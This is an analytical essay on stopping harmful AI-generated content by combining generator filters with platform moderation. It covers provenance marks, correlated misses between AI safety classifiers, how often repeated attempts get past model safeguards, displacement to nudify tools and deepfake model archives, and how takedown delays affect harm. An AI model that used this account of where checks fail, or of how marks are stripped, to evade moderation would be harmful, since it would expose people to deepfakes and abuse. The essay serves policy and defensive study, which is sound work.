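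Bans work best on people with something to lose. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. An Indian marketer with a successful Instagram page said he would never get work again if people caught him doing something shady. Someone running an anonymous account can change its name, delete its old posts and start again.

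### How marks carry information from generator to platform

A generator can mark its files so that platforms don't have to guess where they came from, for example by attaching a signed record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of media and technology companies, publishes a standard for this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit, the *manifest*, as a set of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The generator signs the manifest and ties it cryptographically to the file, so that later tampering is detectable. When someone uploads the file, the platform can check the signature and add a label.

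Screenshots and most upload processes remove the manifest, and a user can delete it before posting, as *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out. A missing manifest doesn't show whether an image is AI-generated, because many real photographs lack one.

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so deleting the attached record does not remove it. Google's SynthID, for example, makes changes that people can't perceive but a detector can. The platform needs access to the right detector, however, and *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) reports that Google controls access to the SynthID detector. People who run an open-source generator can also switch its watermark off. Both watermarks and attached records show only where a file came from, not whether a post is harmful.

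Platforms often ignore the marks they receive. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used ten popular AI tools to make content with standard provenance marks, then uploaded it to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads. They also commonly stripped the marks afterwards, so the next platform has fewer marks to read. An earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator found lower rates: about half of uploads were labelled on YouTube, a third on TikTok and 14% on Instagram. The two tests used different tools and platforms, so they don't show how much labelling has improved.

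Rijsbosch and colleagues also had experts examine 500 public posts. Platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified on subjects that EU law treats as high-risk, such as elections and public health. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Some of the files may never have had a mark, so ignored marks may not account for all the missing labels. The experts also counted convincing fakes made with older techniques such as computer graphics.

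EU law is stricter about adding marks to AI output than about reading them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to make these marks machine-readable, with four more months for systems already on the market. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one measure very large platforms could take against serious risks, but doesn't strictly require them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms that said they looked for marks in files. Few platforms went beyond automatic labels when users broke disclosure rules.

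Labelling only some AI content can also mislead people. Some of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that AI labels made people less likely to believe true claims and more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label.

Fisher and colleagues favour labels, but want rules that also work without them, so that a platform can remove a fake that endangers an election whether or not anyone has shown that AI made it. Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed provenance standards in 2023 because bad actors would ignore them and hardly anyone had adopted them. Adoption has grown since then, but someone determined to deceive can still avoid the marks.

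The upload test casts more doubt on the assumption that a platform will use the evidence it receives. In 39% of uploads, the file arrived with evidence of its origin but the platform did not label it.

### When cheap production changes how content spreads

Daepp and colleagues partly confirm the claim about distribution. Deceptive deepfakes were rarer in both places than their interviewees had expected. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

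But the interviews also revealed a use of AI that makes distribution easier. Propagandists used to paste the same message into many accounts, which made it easy to spot. With AI they can word every post differently, a practice known as AIPasta. An Indian influencer said that fact-checkers notice spam when captions lack variety, and that ChatGPT provides more variety than a hired writer. In an experiment that Daepp and colleagues cite, people were also more likely to mistake varied posts for a genuine consensus. The variation also weakens upload matching, since each version can have a new fingerprint.

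Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few hundred dollars for a fake made without AI covers only one item. At $200 each, a thousand different versions would cost $200,000, so cheap production matters much more to a campaign that depends on volume. Cheap production also helps with targeting, as in the videos Daepp and colleagues describe, which were adapted to the caste and occupation of Indian viewers. In Taiwan, mistakes in converting simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones had long helped people recognise influence operations, and AI helps propagandists avoid them. Schneier adds that developers are connecting AI to tools that will also make distribution easier.

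Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people's attention is limited, however many posts compete for it. They point out that studies found no meaningful effect of Russian accounts on attitudes or voting in the 2016 US election. They also expect AI to help platforms detect coordinated campaigns. The argument about limited attention is stronger against fears of mass persuasion than against fears that a flood of posts will drown out other news. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared such floods to an attack that overloads a website.

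The problem of volume doesn't clearly favour monitoring at the generator. If someone asks one chatbot for 500 versions of a political caption, the provider can review the record of those requests. But if they use an open model, there is no such record, and only the platform has a chance to notice.

### When one view is already the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the argument from distribution doesn't apply to harms that need no audience, such as fake intimate images. Scams with cloned voices don't need to spread either. In one such scam, an employee transferred 220,000 euros because he thought his boss had authorised the payment. Social networks can't stop a scammer who makes the request by phone.

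Narayanan and Kapoor also exempt AI-generated child sexual abuse material from their rule and say that models should refuse to make it. They first exempted intimate images of adults as well, then withdrew the exemption because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still consider it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nudes, since that inconveniences harmless users far less than refusing all emails. So their objection to model-level checks is partly about how many legitimate requests a refusal would block. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

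For dangerous instructions, they would rely on other defences. They argue that much of the information is already online and that an attacker still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. They prefer many defences across society, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, to limits on who can get powerful models. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) warns against depending on such limits, because one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat them.

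Downstream defences also move costs from AI companies to platforms, fact-checkers and journalists. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and suggest that AI companies should pay, through higher taxes or by funding services for victims, as Facebook did with Stop NCII.

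## The case for dividing the work between generator and platform

A provider's filter covers only the provider's own model, and a platform's check misses whatever isn't posted there, such as private chats and messaging apps, as well as any harm that is complete when the user receives the output. Using both helps because each can catch some of what the other lets through. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this strategy, called defence-in-depth, with slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but something harmful gets through the stack only where the holes line up. The slices represent model training, checks in the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand the harm that remains.

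Sextortion, in which someone blackmails a victim over sexual images, can involve several services. Potapov, in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, points out that a text generator can write the messages without producing anything explicit, so its content filter may never flag them. The blackmailer might then clone a trusted person's voice with another tool and fabricate evidence with an image generator. Each provider would have a record of only one step, and the victim would receive the threats on a service that none of them runs. That service might detect an account sending similar messages to many teenagers.

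### How much gets past two checks

Suppose the provider and the platform each miss 20% of harmful items. If their misses are independent, the platform also misses 20% of the items that got past the provider, so 4% of harmful items get through both checks. If the platform misses half of what the provider missed, 10% get through. In the worst case, the two miss exactly the same items, and 20% get through, as they would with one check.

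Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If *p* and *q* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses, then

*share missed by both = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))*

The correlation is 0 when the misses are independent. When both miss rates are 20%, the formula gives 4% plus 16% times *r*, so a correlation of 0.375 produces the 10% in the example.

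Using both checks raises the number of false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, together they flag 1.99% if their errors are independent, and never more than 2%. If they flag the same harmless items, the total is only 1%, so overlapping errors let more harm through but affect fewer innocent users. The companies could avoid most false alarms by blocking only items that both checks flag. With independent errors, that would cut false alarms to 0.01% but let 36% of harmful items through.

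These figures assume that every item faces both checks. Suppose 40% of harmful posts come from open-weight models with no filter. The platform misses 20% of those, and 4% of the rest get past both checks, so 10.4% of all harmful posts get through, even if the two checks miss independently. A gap in coverage can therefore let through as many harmful posts as a large overlap in what the checks miss.

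A miss rate also describes a single attempt, and people can try again. If each check misses 20% of attempts, someone making ten independent attempts would get past one check 89% of the time and past both 34% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a request that fails once will often fail again when reworded. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers with ten tries get past models' safeguards about half the time. Repeated attempts are riskier on a platform, where a user can lose an account and its followers after any failed attempt.

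### Why misses overlap

Two classifiers trained on similar examples tend to miss similar content. If most of the hate speech in both training sets contained slurs, both classifiers may pass a politely worded attack. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, includes a sentence saying that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. OLMo-2-7B passed it, while Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it. A second check by either of those two models would have caught the sentence because their weaknesses differed from OLMo-2-7B's.

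Separate AI monitors often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that errors overlap because models share training data from the public internet, similar tuning with human feedback, and similar architecture. It compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Those correlations probably overstate the problem for moderation, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

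*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, so a provider and a platform that both choose the best classifier available may miss the same things.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation used in their formula by having 15 open-weight models judge factual claims. Two models accepting the same false claim corresponds to two monitors missing the same harmful item. Using probes on the models' internal numbers, they found a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. A second type of probe gave 0.42 and 0.35. If two checks each missed 20% of harmful items and their misses were this correlated, between 8% and 11% of harmful items would get past both, at least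 twice the 4% expected if the misses were independent.

Choosing a checker from another family helped little in that study. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. Accuracy mattered more. In the example, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that gets through from 9.8% to 8.2%, while cutting both miss rates from 20% to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

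Checks that use different evidence can be much closer to independent. In OpenAI's test of its image generator, 27 of the 685 forbidden images got past both the prompt check and the image check, compared with about 20 expected if the checks had missed images independently. The correlation between their misses was only about 0.07, even though one company ran both checks. A platform therefore probably adds more by examining the caption, the account and viewers' reports than by running a classifier similar to the generator's on the same file.

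Differences in policy also affect what a second check catches. *Safety-Flag* notes that the moderation model ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm and so misses most of the harms in one of its test sets. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three moderation models on 257,210 sentences that had passed every filter in a group used to clean training data. Each model judged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences unsafe, though some of those verdicts may be false alarms. Many of the flagged sentences concerned illegal acts or politics, which the filters did not cover. If two checks both leave out a category, neither will catch harms in it, however accurate they are on other categories.

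Some disagreement between moderation systems arises because companies define explicit content differently. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) compared OpenAI's moderation tool with the labels on Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models and pay each other to make content. The two systems agreed on whether a request was explicit in 77% of cases. Agreement rose to 84% when Civitai's mildest adult rating was not counted as explicit. Some of the requests that OpenAI's tool appeared to miss were therefore explicit only under Civitai's broader definition.

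### Where people go when a service blocks them

The main objection to filters at the generator is displacement, since blocked users may go to an open-weight model, a specialised tool or a less careful company. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful requests and the same two checks, each of which independently misses 20%. The provider blocks 800, and the platform misses 40 of the 200 that get through. If half of the 800 blocked users make the same thing elsewhere and post it, the platform misses another 80, or 120 in total. If all of them do, it misses 200, as many as if the provider had no filter. Displacement does more damage when the harm is complete as soon as the user receives the output, because the platform catches none of it.

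Some of the best before-and-after evidence comes from Civitai, where much of what people share is small add-ons that teach an image model a particular face or style. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that the number of deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models, rose sharply in August 2024, when the image model Flux came out. In May 2025, under pressure from regulators and payment companies, Civitai banned models built to depict real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that deepfake makers then organised to save more than 5,000 of these models and upload them to Hugging Face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) adds that the ban could not reach copies on people's own computers or in private channels.

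Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found that a large batch of models from Civitai appeared the next day on CivArchive, a site that indexes models from elsewhere and publishes no content policy. They studied 23,947 models advertised for uses that at least one major hosting site prohibits or restricts. About 41% were copies that one site had taken from another, and about 12% remained available after their original site banned them. Some developers had prepared for removals by using their models' descriptions to link to copies on other sites.

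About three-quarters of these models were for sexual or nude images, many of which would be legal, and only 935 were for depicting real people. The tighter rules also barely changed the number of new models on Civitai itself, which went from 451 in April to 446 in May.

Both episodes show how quickly files can move after a platform removes them, but they are weaker evidence of whether users move too. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of CivArchive's files to storage on Hugging Face and found that 424 accounts had uploaded them. A few hundred committed people can keep a tool available to everyone, even if most of its former users don't follow them. Demand is also concentrated. Ghosh and colleagues found 323 requests to depict real people among 4,847 paid requests on Civitai before the ban, and a small group of users accounted for most of them. Those users probably have the strongest reasons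 to move.

Blocked users can easily turn to "nudify" tools, which undress people in photographs. After the Grok affair, Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* counted 55 such apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites with a combined total of more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Some charged as little as a dollar per image. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that visits to ten leading sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025, while Clothoff, one of the best known, received more than twice its earlier monthly average.

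A visitor to one of these sites may never have tried a mainstream generator, so the traffic does not measure displacement. The rise in reports of abuse imagery does not measure it either. Kamachee and colleagues cite US reports of child exploitation involving generative AI, which rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Better tools and more users could produce that increase even if no filter had pushed anyone elsewhere.

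### How much difference a barrier makes

Some blocked users will find another tool within minutes, but others will give up because they lack the skill, money or patience. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such barriers matter particularly for fake intimate images, because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill. A student who would use a free app to undress a classmate in a photograph may not be willing to install an image model and find the right add-on.

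Filtering the training data of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators, acted as a barrier to explicit images. The developer, Stability AI, trained the first version on web images that included pornography, then removed adult content from the training data for the second. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for explicit images using three terms and got at least 179,345 results for the first version and 128 for the second. For a later version, SDXL, which the developer appears to have trained on adult content again, they got at least 300,000. Changes in the models' design or in users' tastes may explain part of the difference.

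Users could have trained the second version to make explicit images, but few bothered. They could still make such images with the first version, so while the comparison is strong evidence that a barrier changes which tool people use, it is weak evidence that a barrier reduces the total number of explicit images. That total depends on how much trouble it is to use the next best tool, so removing easy substitutes can make a generator's filter more effective.

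App stores can make nudify apps harder to find. ISD still found them easily in both stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer brought them up. ISD did not track what the apps' users did next, but its traffic figures for nudify websites suggest who might be affected if search engines dropped those sites. Just over half of the visits to the ten most popular sites came from people who went straight to the address, and they would probably not notice the change. A quarter came from unpaid search results, and some of those visitors might never find a replacement.

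Online piracy offers evidence about total use. Kamachee and colleagues cite research which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find the pirated copies. The effect may differ in size for AI-made abuse, because someone who wants to humiliate a particular woman has no legitimate substitute, as a film viewer does, and may search for longer.

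### What the two stages would have to share

If a provider and a platform work separately, they lose much of the benefit of having two checks. Three kinds of information would help them work together.

| Information | What the provider could send | What the platform could send | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| File fingerprints | Harmful files that it discovers after delivery | Harmful files that it has removed | Altered copies may not match |
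| Provenance marks | A mark in each file showing which generator made it | Harmful posts that carry the provider's mark | Editing and uploading can remove marks |
| Reports on accounts | Users it suspended for serious misuse | Accounts behind a coordinated campaign | Privacy, and linking one person's accounts |

Fingerprints are most useful for files that the provider identifies as abusive only after a user has received them. A file that the filter blocked never left the company, so its fingerprint would rarely match anything. But if the provider reviews its logs and finds that a user received 50 abusive images last week, platforms that had the fingerprints could stop those files at upload.

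Platforms can use provenance marks to tell providers what their filters missed. When a platform removes an abusive image that carries a provider's mark, it can report the image to that provider, which could then look up the prompt, correct the filter and check what else the account made. Some reports would require no correction because the harm came from the caption. With enough reports, and a human-checked sample of posts that neither company had flagged, the two companies could also estimate how often they both miss the same content.

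Sharing reports on accounts already works at scale for child safety. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of more than 60 technology companies, runs Lantern, a programme through which members warn each other about people who exploit children. According to Potapov, who works for the coalition, Lantern has carried more than two million signals and supported more than 350,000 enforcement actions. These totals are not limited to AI-made content, and they don't show how many of the actions were correct or how much abuse they prevented.

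Privacy is the largest obstacle to extending this kind of sharing. To connect a chatbot user with a social media account, the companies would need something that identifies the person, such as an email address or phone number. People may tell a chatbot about medical problems and other private matters that a platform has no reason to know. A mistaken report could also lock someone out of several services at once. Fingerprints reveal much less about people, so companies can share them with less risk.

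Cost is a particular problem for young companies. Potapov writes that their safety measures rarely grow as fast as their products. A platform also needs staff to act on the reports it receives, or the reports will only add to its backlog.

It is often unclear who should pay for this work or who must act on a warning. Thorn lists tasks for AI developers, companies that host models or training data, social platforms and search engines, and acknowledges that app stores and providers of computing power also have a part. With so many companies involved, each can argue that its efforts are pointless while others do nothing. Kamachee and colleagues reject that argument because a barrier can deter people without being universal. They asked ten developers of open-weight video models about the developers' safeguards and received one brief reply.

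Even a clear warning may not lead to quick action. Hugging Face prohibited sexual content made without consent, yet some models that had moved there from Civitai stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. US laws also divide responsibility. The federal Take It Down Act targets intimate images shared without consent, while an Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards. A platform and a provider could each meet their own obligations without exchanging reports.

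## How much harm is left to prevent when a platform acts

A platform that catches 80% of harmful posts prevents much less than 80% of the harm, because people see a post before it comes down. Recall, the share of harmful posts caught, is the same whether moderators remove a post after ten views or a million. Preventable harm is a better measure. For content whose harm grows with reach, preventable harm depends on how fast a post spreads and how long it stays up.

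Most of the research on this question covers posts written by people, and much of the data predates convincing AI video. Applying the results to AI output assumes that AI-made posts spread about as quickly as those posts did, and that platforms notice them about as quickly.

### What a delay costs

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, model a harmful post as the start of a chain. It prompts other users to write harmful posts, its direct offspring, and each of these can prompt more. The expected number of direct offspring is the post's potential harm, *n∗*, which works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. If *n∗* is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and the expected number of harmful posts, counting the original, is

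*1 + n∗ + n∗² + … = 1 / (1 − n∗)*

With *n∗* = 0.75, the total is four: the original and three others.

A post triggers most of its direct offspring early. At time *s* after posting, the rate is proportional to *(s + c)^−(1 + θ)*. The constant *c* reflects the short wait before people react, which Schneider and Rizoiu set at 30 seconds, and *θ* controls how quickly interest fades. The half-life, the time by which a post has triggered half of its direct offspring, is then

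*half-life = c × (2^(1/θ) − 1)*

If the platform removes the post after a delay *t*, the number of direct offspring it has triggered by then is

*n∗(t) = n∗ × (1 − (c / (c + t))^θ)*

Removal therefore cuts the expected total from *1 / (1 − n∗)* to *1 / (1 − n∗(t))*, and the share of harm it prevents is

*harm reduction = (n∗ − n∗(t)) / (1 − n∗(t))*

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to 479,051 tweets from the second half of 2022 that used the hashtag #climatescam. The median *n∗* was 0.75 and the median half-life was 7.48 minutes, which gives a *θ* of almost exactly 0.25. After 24 hours, *(0.5 / 1440.5)^0.25* is about 0.14, so a post has triggered 86% of its direct offspring, or 0.65 posts. Removing it at that point prevents about 29% of the harm.

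| When the platform acts | Direct offspring by then | Harmful posts in total | Harm reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Immediately after publication | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| After 7.48 minutes | 0.38 | 1.6 | 60% |
| After 1 hour | 0.52 | 2.1 | 47% |
| After 24 hours | 0.65 | 2.8 | 29% |
| After 1 week | 0.69 | 3.2 | 20% |
| Never | 0.75 | 4 | 0% |

Immediate removal prevents only 75% of the harm because the formula counts the original post as harm. Blocking the post before publication prevents all of it, whether the provider refuses to produce the content or the platform stops the upload. A fast upload check can therefore prevent as much of the harm that depends on reach as a generator's filter can, but it can't prevent harm that occurs when the generator delivers the content to the user.

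Removing a post prevents more of the harm when posts trigger more offspring. If *n∗* were 0.9 with the same half-life, removal after 24 hours would prevent 55% of the harm, because each post that never appears would have started a longer chain. Tweets with the hashtag #americafirst had a median *n∗* of 0.44, so removal after 24 hours would prevent only about 13% of their harm, even though their half-life was longer, at about 14 minutes. Schneider and Rizoiu suggest that people who flag content concentrate on posts with an *n∗* above 0.8, but this helps only if they can recognise those posts in time.

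The formula assumes that the platform finds every harmful offspring, and all of their offspring, and removes each one after the same delay. This assumption is optimistic, because finding one post doesn't mean finding the posts it inspired. If the platform removes only the original, the reduction is just *n∗ − n∗(t)*, or 23% after one hour and 10% after 24 hours. For exact copies of a video, the assumption may be too pessimistic, because fingerprint matching can block later copies at upload.

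The delay also changes the value of using two checks. In the earlier example, two independent checks each miss 20% of harmful items, so only 4% get past both. But if the platform takes 24 hours to remove the 16% it catches, and those items spread like the climate tweets, 71% of their harm happens before removal. Including the items that both checks miss, about 15% of the original harm remains. Without the provider's filter, 77% would remain. This comparison assumes that users blocked by the filter don't make the same content elsewhere.

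### What removal prevented on Facebook

Measuring the effect of real removals requires an estimate of how much attention a deleted post would have received. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) estimates this for posts that 2,551 US news sources published on Facebook between mid-December 2020 and mid-January 2021. Daily records showed roughly when a post disappeared and how many likes, shares and comments it had by then. The researchers used the growth of surviving posts on the same page to estimate how many more it would have received, with separate curves for viral posts. They tested the method on 10,000 surviving posts by pretending that each had disappeared, and their predictions of total engagement were within 5%.

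In the three weeks before the attack on the US Capitol, 3,843 posts disappeared after a median of 21 hours. Removal prevented 21.2% of their predicted engagement. The true share was probably lower, because a post could stay up for as long as 24 hours after the last record of it. Among ordinary posts, 78% had at least 80% of their lifetime engagement within a day.

Only 61 of the removed posts were viral, but they received 45% of all engagement with removed posts. The viral posts also stayed up slightly longer, for a median of 24 hours. In the hour before the typical removal, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 engagements and an ordinary post gained 7.5. Removing a viral post an hour earlier would therefore have prevented about 200 times as much engagement, which is a strong reason to review posts in order of likely reach instead of order of arrival.

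Very late removals prevented almost no engagement. On 11 January 2021, five days after the attack, Facebook announced that it would remove content containing the slogan "Stop the Steal", and many older posts disappeared from the next day. Removing posts that had been up for more than 30 hours prevented only 0.6% of their predicted engagement. Schneider and Rizoiu's formula gives 20% for climate tweets removed after a week, so it may exaggerate the benefit of late removal on a platform like Facebook.

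*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) covered more pages than the earlier study and checked them more often. It estimated that removals prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement on news pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* gives more detail. The researchers followed 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in the summer of 2023, checking them every two or six hours. Posts took a median of three hours to gather half their engagement. Among English posts, the most popular 1% received 58% of all engagement.

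Both studies cover only posts that became public, so their figures leave out posts that Facebook blocked at upload, where it prevented all engagement. The figures also leave out harmful posts that Facebook never removed, where it prevented none. The estimates of 21–30% therefore describe removal after publication, not Facebook's moderation as a whole. Goldstein and colleagues also could not see who deleted each post, though the patterns suggested that Facebook usually did. Most of the posts removed in the later study were spam, so the result might differ for political deepfakes, which can take longer to judge.

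### Delays of weeks and months

Removal can take much longer than a day. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined content that platforms had removed as illegal in 2024, using a public EU database in which platforms explain individual moderation decisions and give the dates of posting and removal. By fitting a curve to each platform's delays, it estimated that removal took an average of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

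Copyright complaints made up 92% of the YouTube cases, and they can concern videos that have been online for years. YouTube's average for hate speech was 12 days. On TikTok, the average was one day for material that endangered children, six days for intimate images shared without consent and 54 days for fraud. A platform's overall average is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it acts on any one kind of harm.

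Truong and colleagues also used only cases that a platform had explicitly classified as illegal, while more than 99% of decisions cite the platform's own terms. Those other cases could have much shorter delays. However, the fitted curves give little weight to the longest delays, so Truong and colleagues consider their averages optimistic.

To estimate how such delays affect exposure, they simulated a network of 10,006 accounts with follower links taken from Twitter data. Simulated users post messages and reshare what they see, preferring messages that are recent, popular and appealing. At each step, the platform removes an illegal post with probability

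*1 − e^(−1/τ)*

where *τ* is the average delay, measured in steps. When the platform removes a post, it disappears from every feed.

Removing illegal posts in under nine hours on average cut exposure by about 95–100% compared with no removal. With an average delay of one day, the number of times users saw illegal posts and the number of users who saw any both fell by about 60%. When the average delay exceeded 46 days, removal had almost no effect even on the share of illegal posts in people's feeds. Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube all had average delays longer than that.

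### Why the estimates differ

Removing posts after a delay of about a day prevents 21% of the harm in one study and 60% in another. The studies differ in what they count, how removals are spread over time and how fast posts circulate.

| Source | What it counts as harm | Delay before removal | Speed of spread | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Rizoiu | Harmful posts, including the original | Exactly 24 hours for every post | Half of direct offspring in 7.48 minutes | 29% |
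| Goldstein and colleagues | Likes, shares and comments | Real delays, median 21 hours | 90% of engagement in 30 hours | 21% |
| Edelson and colleagues | Likes, shares and comments | Real delays | Half of engagement in a median of 3 hours | 24–30% |
| Truong and colleagues | Views of illegal posts, and users who see any | Random, one day on average | Depends on simulated resharing | About 60% |

Even within one model, the estimated harm reduction depends on how it is measured. Schneider and Rizoiu describe it as the share of harmful offspring avoided, but their formula counts the original post too. Counting only the offspring would raise the harm reduction for the climate tweets at 24 hours from 29% to 39%.

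Two platforms with the same average delay can prevent very different amounts of harm, depending on how their delays are distributed, because a post does most of its damage early. If every post stays up for exactly 24 hours, the platform never removes one near its peak. With the random delays in the simulation, an average of 24 hours means that about 12% of posts are removed within three hours and half within 17. Those early removals prevent far more harm than the late ones allow.

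The same delay also leaves less harm to prevent where posts spread faster. Schneider and Rizoiu cite typical half-lives of 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. After a day, a typical tweet has gone through 60 half-lives, while a typical YouTube video is still well within its first. Posts in the simulation seem to circulate for a long time, since an average delay of six days still reduced the share of illegal posts in feeds. On Facebook, by comparison, 90% of engagement came within 30 hours.

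The Facebook studies are the best guide to what removal after publication achieves, because they used real posts and real delays. However, they measured engagement instead of reach, because Facebook did not publish how many people saw each post. The simulation is more useful for comparing fast and slow removal on the same network. Its 60% figure is not a forecast for any particular platform, partly because the simulation assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as other posts.

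### Corrections that arrive after the peak

The same timing problem affects X's Community Notes, which add a correction to a post and leave the post up. Volunteers propose notes and rate them. X displays a note widely only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) studied 237,677 posts for which volunteers had written notes between October 2022 and June 2024. It compared posts that displayed a note with similar posts whose proposed notes never qualified for display. In the 12 hours after a note appeared, reposts were 62% lower than expected. The reduction grew from 39% in the first hour to 68% in the twelfth.

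However, the median delay between a post and its note was 18.1 hours, while posts gathered half of their 36-hour reposts in about six hours. Only 13.5% of the displayed notes appeared within that time. As a result, notes reduced total reposts over the 36 hours by 15.3%. Chuai and colleagues estimated that the same notes would have reduced the total by 53.1% if they had all appeared two hours after the post.

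The paper has since been revised. *Nature Communications* accepted it, according to University of Giessen's *Paper in Nature Communications*. University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* gives a slightly lower reduction of 61.2% and reports that notes made authors 94.3% more likely to delete their posts, whereas the earlier version reported a 103.4% increase in the odds of deletion. Neither change affects the conclusion about timing.

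*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result by another method. For each of 6,757 posts with a displayed note, the study combined data from posts without one to estimate what would have happened had the note not appeared. Notes reduced subsequent reposts by 46.1% and total reposts by 11.6%. The 46.1% reduction is smaller than Chuai and colleagues' overall estimate, probably because the study covered March to June 2023. Chuai and colleagues' estimates for those months were between 46% and 55%.

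Slaughter and colleagues also measured views, a closer measure of reach. Notes reduced views after they appeared by only 13.5%, and total views by 5.5%. About 41% of views were still to come when the note appeared, so lateness explains only part of the weak result. A note can persuade someone not to repost a video, but that person has already seen it. If a fake harms the person it shows even when viewers don't believe it, a prompt note prevents much less harm than prompt removal would.

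The speed of a note made a large difference to total reposts:

| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Notes that arrived after 47 hours were followed by 13.6% more new views than expected, perhaps because they drew attention to posts that people had stopped sharing. Notes about altered media were among those with the largest effects on reposts, which is encouraging for efforts to limit deepfakes. However, the comparison doesn't show that the type of content caused the difference.

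All of these estimates are for posts that received a note. Only about 10% of the notes in Chuai and colleagues' data were displayed, so the reduction across all misleading posts on X must be smaller.

### Whether AI can make the notes faster

Delays had shortened only a little by 2025. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) covers notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. The median time from a post to its first helpful note was 15.3 hours. The average was 65.7 hours, because some notes took many days.

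In September 2025, X began accepting Community Notes written by AI systems. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these systems, which they built for X. In June 2026, the system produced 52% of all displayed notes. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. In an independent count, Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

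The AI writer can't start until X sends it a post, which usually happens after users have asked for a note or questioned the post publicly. The median post was 185 minutes old when it reached the feed that required the least evidence of demand, and about ten hours old when it reached the feed that required the most. A tenth of posts reached the fastest feed within nine minutes, so the system can act early on some posts.

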